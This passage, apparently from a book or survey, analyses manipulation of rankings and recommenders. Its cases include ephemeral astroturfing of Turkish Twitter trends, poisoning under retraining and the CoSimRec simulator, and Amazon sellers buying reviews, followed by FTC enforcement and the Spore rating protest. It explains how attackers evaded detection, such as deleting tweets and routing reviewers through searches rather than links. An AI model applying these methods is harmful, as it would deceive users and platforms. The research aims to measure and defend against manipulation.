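During the summer of 2019, fake topics filled almost half of the top five places on Twitter's list of trends in Turkey. Hundreds of accounts tweeted a slogan at the same moment and deleted the tweets within minutes, yet the slogan still appeared on the list. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) exposed this method, which they called ephemeral astroturfing, in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*. The attacks were still going on when the final version of the study came out in 2021.

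In most of the experiments described so far, researchers attacked stored datasets. The Turkish attackers ran businesses, and they targeted a live ranking that Twitter updated every five minutes. The national trends were the same for everyone in Turkey rather than personalised, so the fake accounts didn't need histories like those of real users. They only had to produce a big enough burst of tweets. Twitter also had tailored trends, which Elmas and colleagues couldn't study.

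### How a topic could trend without any tweets

Twitter calculated its list of trends from recent tweets and favoured topics that were rising suddenly. Tweets still counted after they were deleted. Deleting them stopped other users from reporting them as spam and made the owners of hijacked accounts less likely to notice them. It also left the new trend's page almost empty, so the attackers' client could fill it with its own message.

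The researchers suspected that a "free followers" service was stealing passwords for the attackers, because fake trends advertised it. To observe an attack from a compromised account, they opened a new account and signed it up for the service. Over the next six months, the account posted 563 tweets that the researchers hadn't written. Each combined a slogan with random words from a Turkish word list, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".

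The nonsense made the attacks easy to recognise in an archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. The researchers labelled 4,255 trends by hand, five for each day from January 2017, and found that about a fifth were fake. They then wrote a simple rule that classed a trend as fake if the archive held at least four deleted nonsense tweets about it and more than 45% of all the nonsense tweets about it had been deleted. Four tweets in a 1% sample imply about 400 on Twitter. On later trends set aside for testing, the rule flagged no genuine trends and missed about 1% of the fake ones.

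The rule identified more than 19,000 different fake topics in the whole archive between June 2015 and September 2019, promoted by over 108,000 accounts. Both figures are minimums, because a 1% sample misses some attacks. Fake topics made up only 6.6% of topics in Turkey's top 50, but the attackers were aiming for the top of the list. From mid-June to the end of August 2019, fake topics averaged 27% of the daily top ten in Turkey and 47.5% of the top five. The top-five share peaked at 68% on 19 June, four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election. Some fake topics also spread to the worldwide list, where they averaged about 20% of the top ten.

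The evidence that these attacks changed the ranking is unusually good. In 71% of the cases the researchers could time precisely, the attackers had deleted all their tweets before the topic reached the list. In about 90%, the deleted tweets made up at least half of the archived tweets about the topic up to that point. Attacked topics typically trended about five minutes after the tweets that mentioned them, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. A slogan nobody was discussing is very unlikely to have reached the top five without an attack.

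Elmas and colleagues also estimated that 95% of attacks succeeded, but this figure is probably too high. Their rule could detect only attacks with hundreds of tweets, so it would have missed small attacks that failed.

### Who was paying, and what Twitter did

The attackers sold trends as a service. One group of accounts promoted 80 slogans for Turkey's main opposition party and 80 for the governing party. Of the 6,566 fake topics that trended in 2019, 1,421 advertised betting websites. Another 1,219 were appeals to the government, including food engineers' requests for jobs, and 802 were political slogans or smears.

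Many of the accounts belonged to real people. The researchers examined 1,031 that were still active and judged that human owners were still using 486 of them, probably without knowing about the attacks. They spoke to 13 of these owners. Some didn't know that anyone else was using their account, while others knew but felt helpless or didn't think it was worth dealing with.

Elmas and colleagues reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019, and the company acknowledged that they were happening. After a second report in June 2020, Twitter replied that it would pass the information to the relevant team. By February 2021 the researchers had seen no sign of progress, although they had suggested a simple remedy, penalising a topic for every deleted tweet.

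*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) extended the records to 2022 and counted about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 attacking accounts. Twitter had purged these accounts in bulk at least six times since June 2018, but the attackers replaced them each time. In the largest purge, in October and November 2021, more than 10,000 accounts stopped attacking. Fake trends made up an average of 30% of the top five in 2021. Their share fell to 10% by March 2022 but rose again to 20% by November. The attacks were still going on in April 2023.

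The attackers seem to have kept accounts in reserve, or bought them from someone who did. Of the accounts Twitter hadn't suspended, 65% first took part in an attack more than a year after they were opened. (Dormant accounts also feature in the Romanian TikTok case of 2024, which a later section covers.) Twitter's purge helped for only a few months, because other accounts could exploit the same flaw.

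### Did anyone join in?

Because the attackers had invented these topics, researchers could use them to study the effect of appearing on the trends list. This is normally difficult because the event that makes a topic trend, such as a football match, also makes people tweet about it. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023) used 418 of the fake Turkish hashtags from July 2019 and 75 hashtags from that year's Indian election. Volunteers for the BJP, one of India's leading parties, had promoted the Indian hashtags by posting prepared messages at agreed times.

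They removed the tweets that belonged to the campaigns and divided the rest into two groups. If someone a user followed had already tweeted the hashtag, they assumed that the user had learned of it from that person. If not, they assumed that the user had seen it on the trends list. For each hashtag, they then fitted this model to the number of new tweets in every five-minute period:

log(expected tweets) = a + λD + τt + γDt + βE

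Here a is the hashtag's usual level of activity, t is time, and D is 0 before the hashtag trends and 1 afterwards. E counts tweets from users who had learned of the hashtag through people they followed. λ is the jump when the hashtag reaches the list, and γ is the change in the rate of growth after that. A λ of 0.83, for example, means 130% more tweets, because e^0.83 is about 2.3.

The estimated jump was between 60% and 130%, but this came to only about one extra tweet a minute, and it faded quickly. Tweeting had been growing before the hashtags trended, and afterwards the growth stopped or reversed. Moving from the top 50 to the top ten added about 4%, which was not statistically significant.

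The true effect could be bigger. Some users who followed an account that had tweeted the hashtag may have missed that tweet and found the hashtag on the trends list, but the method gives the list no credit for them. It also can't detect people who read about a topic without tweeting. Even so, Schlessinger and colleagues thought that the true effect was probably still modest. (One of them was a paid consultant to Twitter while they were revising the paper.)

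The effect also varies widely between hashtags, which an average doesn't show. Attackers pushed the name of a café in Samsun onto the list, but only the fake accounts ever tweeted it, and the boost disappeared when the attackers stopped. In September 2018 they did the same with a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out", which provoked a national controversy. Its boost grew because real people took it up, many of them to condemn it. Newspapers covered it, and several academic studies treated it as a spontaneous outburst by the Turkish public because the tweets that started it were gone.

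### Why a boost usually fades

Recommendations also change without any attack, because users, items, data and the model itself change over time. This is called temporal drift. It can gradually weaken the effect of false data in several ways, the simplest being that new real behaviour dilutes the fake behaviour.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose a recommender scores an item by its recent interactions. An interaction counts as 1 on the day it happens, and its weight halves every seven days, so it keeps 0.9057 of its weight from one day to the next:

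today's score = 0.9057 × yesterday's score + today's interactions

An item with 20 real interactions a day settles at a score of 20 ÷ (1 − 0.9057), or 212, where the 20 new interactions replace what the score loses each day. If an attacker adds 200 fake interactions at once, the score rises by 94%. After seven days the fake interactions still add 100 to the score, which is 47% of its normal level. After 28 days they add 12.5, or 6%.

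How long a boost lasts therefore depends on how quickly the service discounts old behaviour. Twitter's trends list discounted it very quickly, so the attackers needed only a few minutes of activity, but they had to attack again whenever they wanted a topic back on the list. On a film site that weighted all ratings equally, regardless of age, fake ratings would lose influence only as real ones accumulated. The simulations in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* support this, since an item became harder to attack as the number of real users in the targeted group grew relative to the number of fake ones.

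### When a boost grows

The calculation above assumes that real users don't react to the item's higher score. If they see the item more often because of it, some of them will click, and their clicks are genuine. Let g be the number of extra real interactions a day for each unit of extra score. The extra score then changes like this:

tomorrow's extra score = (0.9057 + g) × today's extra score

The boost shrinks if g is below 0.094 and grows if g is above it. These are the results for the same attack with three values of g, as a percentage of the normal score:

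| Days after the attack | No reaction (g = 0) | Weak reaction (g = 0.05) | Strong reaction (g = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +94% | +94% | +94% |
| 7 | +47% | +69% | +113% |
| 14 | +24% | +50% | +135% |
| 28 | +6% | +27% | +192% |

The threshold is harder to reach than it may look. With 200 units of extra score, a g of 0.094 means about 19 more real interactions a day, nearly doubling the item's usual 20. Before the attack, the item was getting 20 interactions a day from a score of 212, which is also 0.094 per unit. The boost therefore grows only if each unit of fake score attracts more people than a unit of the item's ordinary score did. This could happen if the attack lifts the item past a cutoff, such as from 11th place into a top-ten list, so that many people see it for the first time, or if the item is good but has been overlooked. The growth can't go on forever, because only so many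 people might be interested in the item.

New items are probably the most likely to benefit from manipulation. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulated a site with 50 items where users tend to choose what to review by its average rating so far. One malicious reviewer gave the worst item the highest rating and the best item the lowest. Without earlier honest reviews, these two ratings noticeably distorted the later rankings, mainly by raising the worst item. When each item already had five or ten honest reviews, the extra error was close to negligible.

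In the same simulation, giving false ratings to many items did less harm than giving them to two. Fujisaki and Yang suggest that a broad attack reduces the differences between items that make users favour one over another. Much of the damage also disappeared when 10% of users were contrarians who preferred to review items with low average ratings. The attack always came near the start, so the simulation doesn't show what a later or repeated attack would do.

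Feedback loops can also concentrate attention without an attacker. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops (2025)* modelled an online shop that regularly retrained its recommender on customers' latest purchases. With most of the recommenders tested, purchases became more concentrated on a small set of items. An attacker who got an item into that set early might not need to do anything more, though the simulation didn't test this.

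Fujisaki and Yang cite a randomised experiment with real people, by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in which a small artificial boost to an early rating had large effects on later ones. So the strong reaction in the table is possible, although the café in Samsun shows that it doesn't always happen. A later section covers what happened to Amazon products in the weeks after their sellers bought reviews.

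### New models and old surrogates

A live service also retrains its model, daily or more often in some cases. Retraining replaces the numbers the model has learned, but it doesn't remove an attack if the fake profiles are still in the data, because the new model will learn from them again, perhaps with different results.

The users affected by an attack can change considerably during a single training run. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, injected fake users into the Gowalla dataset, trained two types of recommender on it, and checked the recommendations at ten points during training. They counted a user as affected if a target item appeared in that user's top 50. Most users were never affected, and almost none were affected at all ten checks. Most of those affected at least once switched between affected and unaffected several times. A single hit ratio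 from one finished model doesn't capture these changes. If they continue from one retraining to the next, a promoted item may reach different people each time.

Attackers have a similar problem, because they have to build their surrogate models from past behaviour. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker trains a surrogate on interactions that some users have made public, such as product reviews. On a live service, that surrogate could be out of date by the time the fake profiles took effect.

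Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, developed a test that gives some idea of how much a few months' delay matters, although it was designed to study retraining and includes no attacks. Using five-star book reviews by 1,488 users of the website Goodreads, they trained one model on the reviews up to the end of 2013 and another on those reviews plus the ones from 2014. They then tested how well each model predicted books that the same users had liked in each year.

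Plasticity measures how well a method adapts, using the newer model's advantage over the older one on the 2014 books. The newer model put the right book in the top 20 for 18 percentage points more users with a nearest-neighbour method, and for 28 points more with matrix factorisation. An attacker using a surrogate from 2013 would have the same disadvantage as the older model. But natural drift would produce smaller gaps than these. The researchers created a sudden change by giving new identities to half of the books in the 2014 data, which the older model therefore could not recommend.

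Stability measures whether a method still performs well on the 2013 books after learning from the newer data. Matrix factorisation lost about one percentage point and the nearest-neighbour method gained almost four. These models evidently kept old patterns when retrained on all the data, so they would probably also keep patterns from fake profiles unless the service deleted the profiles or stopped using old data.

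An attacker can also respond to changes instead of submitting everything at once. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) studied models that learn from data as it arrives, and found that attacks designed for such models worked much better than attacks that ignored how they learn. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) showed that an attacker can do almost as well as possible without knowing what data will come next. Both papers concern machine learning in general rather than recommenders. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still listed attacks on continually updated models as a subject for future research, with personalised recommendation among its examples.

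### Separating an attack from ordinary change

Drift can also make an attack look more successful than it was. Suppose a target item appears in 2.0% of users' recommendation lists before an attack and 3.0% afterwards. It is tempting to credit the attack with the whole percentage point. But suppose that similar items, which nobody attacked, rose from 2.0% to 2.6% over the same period, perhaps because of a holiday or a change to the model. The estimated effect of the attack is then:

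(3.0 − 2.0) − (2.6 − 2.0) = 0.4 percentage points

Ordinary change over time accounted for more than half of the apparent effect. Neither live test of fake co-visits on YouTube made this kind of comparison.

The calculation is valid only if the target would have changed as much as the similar items had nobody attacked it. Attackers don't choose their targets at random, so this may be false. A seller who buys fake clicks for a new product may also be advertising it and cutting its price. Investigators can check whether the target and the similar items changed by similar amounts in the weeks before the attack, but this won't help if the advertising began on the same day as the fake clicks.

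The attack may also affect the comparison items. If they compete with the target for places on the same lists, some will lose places to it, making the attack look stronger than it is. Items that closely resemble the target may rise with it, making the attack look weaker. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* found this second effect in simulation: an attack changed the predictions for other items in proportion to how closely they were related to the target. The best comparison items are similar enough to the target that their rankings normally rise and fall with its own, but are not its closest competitors or the items most closely related to it.

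Claims about defences need the same caution. Fake trends fell from 25% of Turkey's top five trends in May 2020 to 11% that November. Elmas couldn't tell whether Twitter had started blocking the attacks or whether customers had bought fewer trends during the pandemic lockdowns.

### Testing an attack over repeated retraining

Researchers with a stored dataset can avoid much of this uncertainty, because they can run the same months twice. A sound test would go like this:

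1. Divide the data by date, and let the attacker use only the earlier part.
2. Train the recommender on the earlier part, then add the fake profiles on a chosen day.
3. Add the later data in order, retraining the model every day or week as a real service would.
4. Run an identical copy without the fake profiles.
5. After each retraining, compare how many users see the target item in the two versions, and continue well after the attack has stopped.

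Dividing the data by date prevents the attacker from learning about the future. Many studies instead set aside interactions at random, so a model may train on someone's behaviour in June and have to predict what the same person did in May. The order of the data can also reveal information about hidden ratings. Shirali (2022), in *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process*, used only the order of ratings in a MovieLens dataset to guess hidden ones, and changed the measured performance by about 1%, which is enough to affect close comparisons between methods.

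Both versions also need several runs with different random starting points, because results can vary by chance even without an attack, as they did in the IndirectAD film tests. The results should include both the boost's peak and how long it lasted, because an item that reaches 5% of users for one day gets less exposure than one that reaches 1% for a month.

This test can measure dilution and the effects of retraining, but not feedback. The people in a stored dataset never saw the altered recommendations, so their later behaviour can't show how they would have reacted. Researchers need a live experiment or simulated users to measure feedback.

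Very few studies of attacks on recommenders include repeated retraining. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) noted that many simulations of feedback without an attacker also leave it out. One exception, *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026), puts fake accounts, simulated users and a changing recommender into one loop. At each step, the fake accounts interact with the target items, the recommender updates its rankings, and the simulated users respond to what they see. Their responses then affect the next rankings. *CoSimRec* pairs every run with another that has the same users and items but no attack.

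The main experiments had 200 simulated accounts, 1,000 items and 30 steps. Forty of the items were targets. Li and colleagues measured the share of places on users' top-ten lists that went to target items, then subtracted the share in the twin run. The table gives the difference in percentage points when the fake accounts worked closely together:

| Data | Random recommendations | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by popularity, personal taste and other signals |
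|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

The effects in the music simulation were very large, but the simulated service was tiny and the fake accounts produced 1,120 interactions with the targets. The effect shrank when the researchers added more users without enlarging the attack, as expected, because the fake interactions then made up a smaller share of the total.

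They also tested a neural network that retrained during the simulation, using nine films as targets, one at a time. The fake profiles linked the target to popular films, as in a bandwagon attack. The profiles had essentially no effect until they equalled 20% of the number of users, when the effect was still tiny. At 25%, the target's share of all the places on users' lists rose by about 3.5 percentage points. A film can appear only once on each list, so if the lists had ten places, this gain would amount to a place on about a third of all lists. That is a strong effect, but few attackers could create one fake account for every four real users. Optimised attacks such as IndirectAD had some effect with far fewer accounts, but those tests didn't include repeated retraining, so it isn't clear which approach would do better on a changing service.

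CoSimRec's simulated users are a weak point because their reactions follow formulas the researchers chose. For the news data, Li and colleagues also fitted a model to real clicks and got a slightly larger effect, but that model was only moderately good at predicting who would click. The main measure is an average over the whole simulation, during which the fake accounts can stay active. It shows how much exposure a campaign gained while it was running, but not how quickly the boost would fade once the accounts stopped.

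## Bought reviews on Amazon and fake reviews on Yelp

Researchers programmed the behaviour of the fake accounts in CoSimRec and in most experiments since 2004. But review sites and online shops already contain many false reviews that real people wrote, often for money. Two studies have used such reviews to measure the effects of manipulation, and their results seem to conflict. In one, removing the reviews labelled as spam barely changed the predictions of standard recommenders. In the other, Amazon sellers who bought reviews sold more.

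### Taking the spam out

*An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks* (Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, 2021) compares recommenders trained on four sets of reviews from Yelp and Amazon before and after removing everyone labelled as a spammer.

The spam labels for Yelp came from the site's own filter, which sets suspicious reviews aside. Amazon publishes no list of suspicious reviews, so a review there was labelled spam if it gave 4 or 5 stars and at most 40% of its votes were "helpful". On both sites, anyone who had written at least one spam review was labelled a spammer.

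| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings per user | Labelled spammers | Prediction shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp hotels | 5,027 | 72 | 1.2 | 14.9% | 0.087–0.159 |
| Yelp restaurants | 34,523 | 129 | 1.9 | 20.3% | 0.119–0.160 |
| Amazon beauty | 167,725 | 29,004 | 1.5 | 3.6% | 0.110–0.130 |
| Amazon health | 311,636 | 39,539 | 1.4 | 4.1% | 0.100–0.105 |

The last column gives the range across five algorithms: an item-item method and four kinds of matrix factorisation. Prediction shift here ignores direction, so a rise of 0.2 and a fall of 0.2 average to 0.2 instead of cancelling out. Even measured this way, the shifts were far below the 0.5 to 1.5 that Shrestha and colleagues cite from simulated attacks. They doubted that such small changes could promote or demote a product. (The highest figure, 0.160, comes from an algorithm that scores items for ranking and doesn't predict ratings,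 so it isn't even in stars.)

After the spammers were removed, the overall hit ratio hardly changed and sometimes rose, although the researchers had expected fewer attacked items in users' top-five lists. With the item-item method, the ratio went from 3.1% to 3.2% for Yelp hotels and from 0.013% to 0.012% for Amazon health products. Based on a later breakdown by type of user, the researchers say that removing spammers did make attacked items appear less often, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figures. The safest reading is that the spam had no clear effect on how often the recommenders listed the attacked items.

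Accuracy also changed little. Four of the algorithms predict ratings, and each was compared on the four datasets. In 13 of these 16 comparisons, the typical prediction error changed by less than 0.01 stars.

Shrestha and colleagues also grouped the genuine users by how closely their ratings matched the consensus, because an average can hide larger effects on some people. On Yelp, removing spammers improved predictions for almost every group. On Amazon, it mostly helped people with unusual tastes, who made up 25% to 29% of genuine users, and made predictions worse for mainstream users. The researchers suggest that Amazon's spammers rate much as mainstream users do, so removing them also removes useful information.

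A simpler explanation is that every Amazon review labelled as spam gave 4 or 5 stars, because the definition required it. Removing those reviews takes high ratings out of the data, so predicted ratings should fall a little. That would make predictions more accurate for people who dislike what most customers like and less accurate for the rest, even if all of the reviews were sincere.

### Why the small effect doesn't settle much

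The labels are an imperfect guide to which reviews are fake, since an enthusiastic review that nobody finds helpful may only be badly written, and a convincing fake may collect many helpful votes. Brett Hollenbeck, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that fakes are hard to recognise because their writers have a strong financial reason to get past Amazon's filter. The most convincing fakes probably stayed in the data that Shrestha and colleagues treated as clean.

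The spam in the data was also unlikely to work as a shilling attack. The average person in the Yelp hotel data had rated 1.2 hotels. Someone who rates a single hotel can raise its average score, but can't link it to other hotels the way a fake profile with filler ratings does. Many of the labelled reviewers were probably trying to persuade readers rather than influence the recommender.

The comparison with simulated attacks is uneven because a simulated attacker aims many carefully built profiles at one target, while the real spam came from thousands of people with different aims, spread over many products. The real figures may even be too high, because removing a fifth of a site's users at random and retraining would also change its predictions, and the paper doesn't report by how much.

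Shrestha and colleagues tested standard algorithms on stored reviews, not the recommenders that Yelp and Amazon ran. Yelp had already set aside the reviews its filter caught, so the version of the Yelp data with spammers is closer to a Yelp without a filter. The study is good evidence that everyday review spam affects collaborative filtering much less than a designed attack does in simulation, but weak evidence about what a designed attack would do to a live site.

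### Finding the sellers who buy reviews

Watching people buy the reviews is the best way around the labelling problem. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they could find about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

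A seller would post a picture of the product and offer a refund in return for a five-star review. To avoid detection by Amazon, sellers told the reviewer what to search for on the site and how to recognise the product in the results, instead of sending a link. The reviewer paid full price so that Amazon would mark the review as a "Verified Purchase", and the seller sent the refund through PayPal once the review was up. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered an extra payment, which averaged $6.24.

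Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 products by choosing posts more or less at random and following the sellers' search instructions. The first and last posts about a product gave the approximate start and end of its campaign. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, but some lasted more than a month.

These products already had a median age of five months and a median of 45 reviews. Their ratings were good, averaging 4.4 stars, slightly higher than their competitors'. Almost none came from well-known brands.

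Buying reviews is cheap for a seller with a good profit margin. For example, if a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller refunds the reviewer $27.37, which covers the price, sales tax and the PayPal fee, and gets $23 from Amazon after an 8% commission. Including the $15 product, the review costs the seller $19.37. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it leads to 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Buying reviews is therefore most profitable for products that are cheap to make relative to their price, which are often the worse ones. He and colleagues expected few fake reviews attacking rivals' products because the seller in such a nuke attack would have to refund the full price of someone else's product, and other competitors would share the benefit.

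### During and after a campaign

The researchers tracked each product on Amazon before, during and after its campaign. They compared it with 2,714 competing products that nobody had seen buying reviews, chosen because they often appeared on the same pages of search results. The changes below come from their statistical models, which allow for lasting differences between products and for events that affected all products in the same week:

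| Measure | First two weeks of campaign | Following weeks | First two weeks after last post | Following weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly rating (stars) | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| Reviews per week | +56% | +38% | +6% | −21% |
| Sales rank | −23% | −22% | −5% | +9% |
| Position in search results | −34% | −35% | −16% | −13% |

The first two columns of figures are changes from the eight weeks before the campaign, and the last two are changes from the campaign's final four weeks. A lower number is better for both kinds of rank. The +0.03 and −0.03 in the top row are too small to distinguish from chance.

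Ratings rose only briefly. Two months after the last recruiting post, they were lower than when the campaign began, and sales had also fallen back. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% after recruiting stopped. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new ratings two months after recruiting stopped were one star. Customers who left one-star reviews often complained that the product had broken or was a waste of money. He et al. take this as evidence that fake reviews had misled customers into buying poor products, although a rating is only a rough guide to how much a customer lost.

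The products' search position, by contrast, stopped improving after a campaign but didn't substantially worsen for at least two months, even while sales were falling. Because the products were still easy to find, the researchers attribute the fall in sales to the worse ratings.

On average, then, the boost faded once sellers stopped buying reviews. New products with very few reviews gained much more at first, in line with Fujisaki and Yang's simulation, but their ratings later fell the furthest.

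Amazon found many of the fake reviews. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers were seen buying them, compared with 23% on other products. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and most of the buying campaigns had ended by then. Deleting the reviews also didn't lower the products' position in the search results.

### The purge of March 2020

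This doesn't prove that the reviews caused the extra sales, because sellers tended to start buying reviews when sales were falling, and they cut prices and advertised more at the same time. The paid reviewers' own purchases also count as sales. On average, weekly reviews nearly doubled from about six, while weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. The reviewers could have bought all of the extra units themselves, although the two averages come from partly different sets of products.

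In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted a huge number of reviews without its usual delay. Some sellers happened to have just begun recruiting reviewers, and their review counts hardly rose. This gave He and colleagues a better comparison, between these products and ones whose sellers had bought reviews at other times.

The model estimated the difference in the logarithm of sales rank at −0.375. Since e^−0.375 is 0.69, successful campaigns left sales rank about 31% lower (better) than it would have been without them. (The 2021 draft gives 45.5%, which is the same gap as a percentage of the lower rank, since e^0.375 is 1.455.) Both groups had paid people to buy their products, so the comparison should remove most of the reviewers' own purchases from the estimate. The groups' prices, coupons and advertising also changed by similar amounts.

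The study's weak point is that the unlucky group was small. It had fewer than 80 products, and only 48 remained after the researchers matched them with similar products in the other group. The pandemic lockdowns also began in the weeks after the purge. The model accounts for shocks that affected every product in the same week, but not for one that hit a few dozen of these products especially hard. When the researchers assumed the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference between the groups disappeared, which makes a coincidence less likely. The study is still much stronger evidence of an effect on sales than exists for most of the attacks in this field.

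### Sales rank is not a recommendation

Amazon's Best Seller Rank orders the products in a category by how well they have been selling. It is the same for every visitor, whatever they have bought before. A better rank means that people bought more of a product, but it isn't evidence that Amazon recommended it to anyone.

Search position is closer to a recommendation, because Amazon's software chooses the order in which shoppers see the products. Products' search positions improved during the campaigns. This is one of the few cases where independent researchers have seen a live ranking change after manipulation by real sellers. But the evidence that the reviews caused this change is weaker than the evidence that they affected sales, because the researchers used the purge to test only sales rank. The reviewers had also searched for particular words, picked out the product and bought it. If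 Amazon's software learns from what people buy after a search, those actions could have raised the product's position even if the reviews had no effect.

He and colleagues did not study personalised suggestions, such as the products Amazon picks for a returning customer. Shrestha and colleagues studied personalised predictions, but not the star ratings or search results that shoppers see. Their findings therefore do not contradict each other. A bought review can pay for itself by persuading readers, raising the displayed rating and perhaps moving the product up in search results, even if it barely changes the predictions made by collaborative filtering.

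When customers buy a product because they believed a fake review, their purchases could also affect later personalised recommendations, and deleting the review would not remove those purchases. Neither study tested this effect, and testing it would require Amazon's own records.

### What the reviews cost shoppers

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, by Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), measured how much worse off fake reviews leave buyers, which a sales increase doesn't show. It used an online shopping experiment that randomly varied whether and how fake reviews appeared. People who saw the fakes were more likely to choose lower-quality products. By one account of the experiment, the loss was about 12 cents for each dollar spent. Because the researchers controlled which reviews people saw, this is direct evidence that fake reviews change choices even when the recommendations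 stay the same.

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated how fake reviews affect a whole market, including how sellers adjust their prices. They combined data on about 1,500 products found in the same kind of Facebook groups with a survey of Amazon shoppers. The shoppers knew roughly how common fake reviews were but were poor at telling which products used them. In the resulting model, fake reviews let the median seller who bought them charge $0.23 more, while the median honest seller charged $0.06 less to compete. The net loss to consumers was about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price.

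That is much smaller than the loss in the shopping experiment, partly because the model counts the benefit of honest sellers' lower prices. The model depends on assumptions about how shoppers interpret ratings. In the 2024 draft, Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating fake reviews, but the 2025 version concludes that the reviews ultimately harm the platform. Even then, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, the model suggests that quietly removing fakes, as Amazon does now, costs a platform the most revenue in the short run. The platform loses the sales the fakes would have generated, and shoppers who don't know about the removals don't trust the remaining reviews any more than before.

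Bought reviews may also influence shoppers who never read them, now that Amazon displays AI-written summaries of customer reviews. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* reports that these summaries give fake reviews disproportionate weight. Sellers who manipulated reviews received more positive summaries than others with similar average ratings, and their sales rank improved more than their competitors' after Amazon introduced the summaries. The analysis had to use proxies to identify products likely to have fake reviews, so it shares some of the uncertainty of the Yelp and Amazon labels.

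### The American rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted against bought reviews before it had a specific rule on them. In February 2019, it brought a case against a weight-loss supplement seller that had bought reviews on Amazon. Its Consumer Review Rule took effect on 21 October 2024, according to the law firm KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026).

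The rule bans fake reviews, undisclosed reviews by company insiders and their relatives, and payment that depends on a review being positive. The last ban fits the Facebook trade exactly, even if the reviewer bought and used the product. Penalties were up to $53,088 per violation at the end of 2025, according to Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule*. A seller who bought 20 reviews could in theory be fined over a million dollars, which would greatly change the calculation in the $25 example if sellers thought they were likely to be caught, but many might not. Of the products that He and colleagues could match to a US trademark record, 84% belonged to sellers in China, where an American fine may be hard to collect.

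The FTC was slow to begin enforcement. Its first public step came on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, telling them to stop any banned practices and confirm in writing what they had done. The same month, it cancelled its earlier settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one for generating customer reviews. DLA Piper (2025) called the cancellation exceptionally rare.

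Court action followed in 2026. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller, and a complaint filed on 11 May against Premium Home Service. According to the complaint, Premium Home Service deceived customers by posing as a series of local repair businesses, employed no technicians, and wrote and bought five-star reviews for its invented firms. To prove a breach of the rule, the government has to show that a company wrote or bought fake reviews, but not that the reviews raised its ranking, so even a successful case may leave no public record of how they affected recommendations.

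## Real users acting together: the Spore protest and reordered playlists

In September 2008, about 2,000 people gave the computer game *Spore* one star on Amazon, mostly because of its copy protection. The publisher, Electronic Arts (EA), used a form of digital rights management (DRM) that let buyers activate the game only three times before they had to contact the company. Nobody seems to have paid for the ratings, and most probably came from real people using their own accounts.

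Research on shilling generally doesn't count such a protest as an attack, a position that became harder to defend in 2024, when an experiment with music playlists showed that a few hundred real fans could influence a recommender far out of proportion to their numbers.

### One star for *Spore*

In the first days of the Spore protest, Benenson (2008), in *Spore losing the DRM Fight*, counted 14 one-star reviews from people who refused to buy a game with DRM. He looked for a campaign behind them and found none. The blogs BoingBoing and Kotaku linked to his post, and the number soon reached 144. A few days later, a reader of Techdirt's *Did Amazon Delete Spore Reviews?* (2008) posted a breakdown in which 2,016 of 2,216 reviews gave one star. The average across all the reviews was 1.2 stars, while the 200 that gave more than one star averaged 3.7.

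The campaign group Defective by Design then made an organised appeal, *Spore and More*, asking Amazon customers to rate, review and tag the game, which already had 2,226 one-star reviews. The group's members had been tagging the game before that, so they may have written some of the earlier reviews too, but the appeal can't have produced most of the one-star reviews.

The ratings don't seem to have put many shoppers off. *Spore* was Amazon's best-selling video game despite an average of 1.5 stars, according to Engadget's *Amazon users slam Spore for DRM* (2008). It sold a million copies that month (Milian, 2008, *Spore SecuROM copy protection system draws lawsuit*), though it might have sold more without the protest. EA apologised and raised the activation limit from three to five, so the protest's effect on the publisher is clearer than any effect on sales.

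Researchers later assumed that the ratings had skewed Amazon's recommendations for *Spore*, but the public evidence covers only the game's average rating and sales rank. If Amazon's lists of related products still used page views, as they did in 2002, thousands of visits from protesters could have affected those lists more than the ratings did.

### Real people, misleading stars

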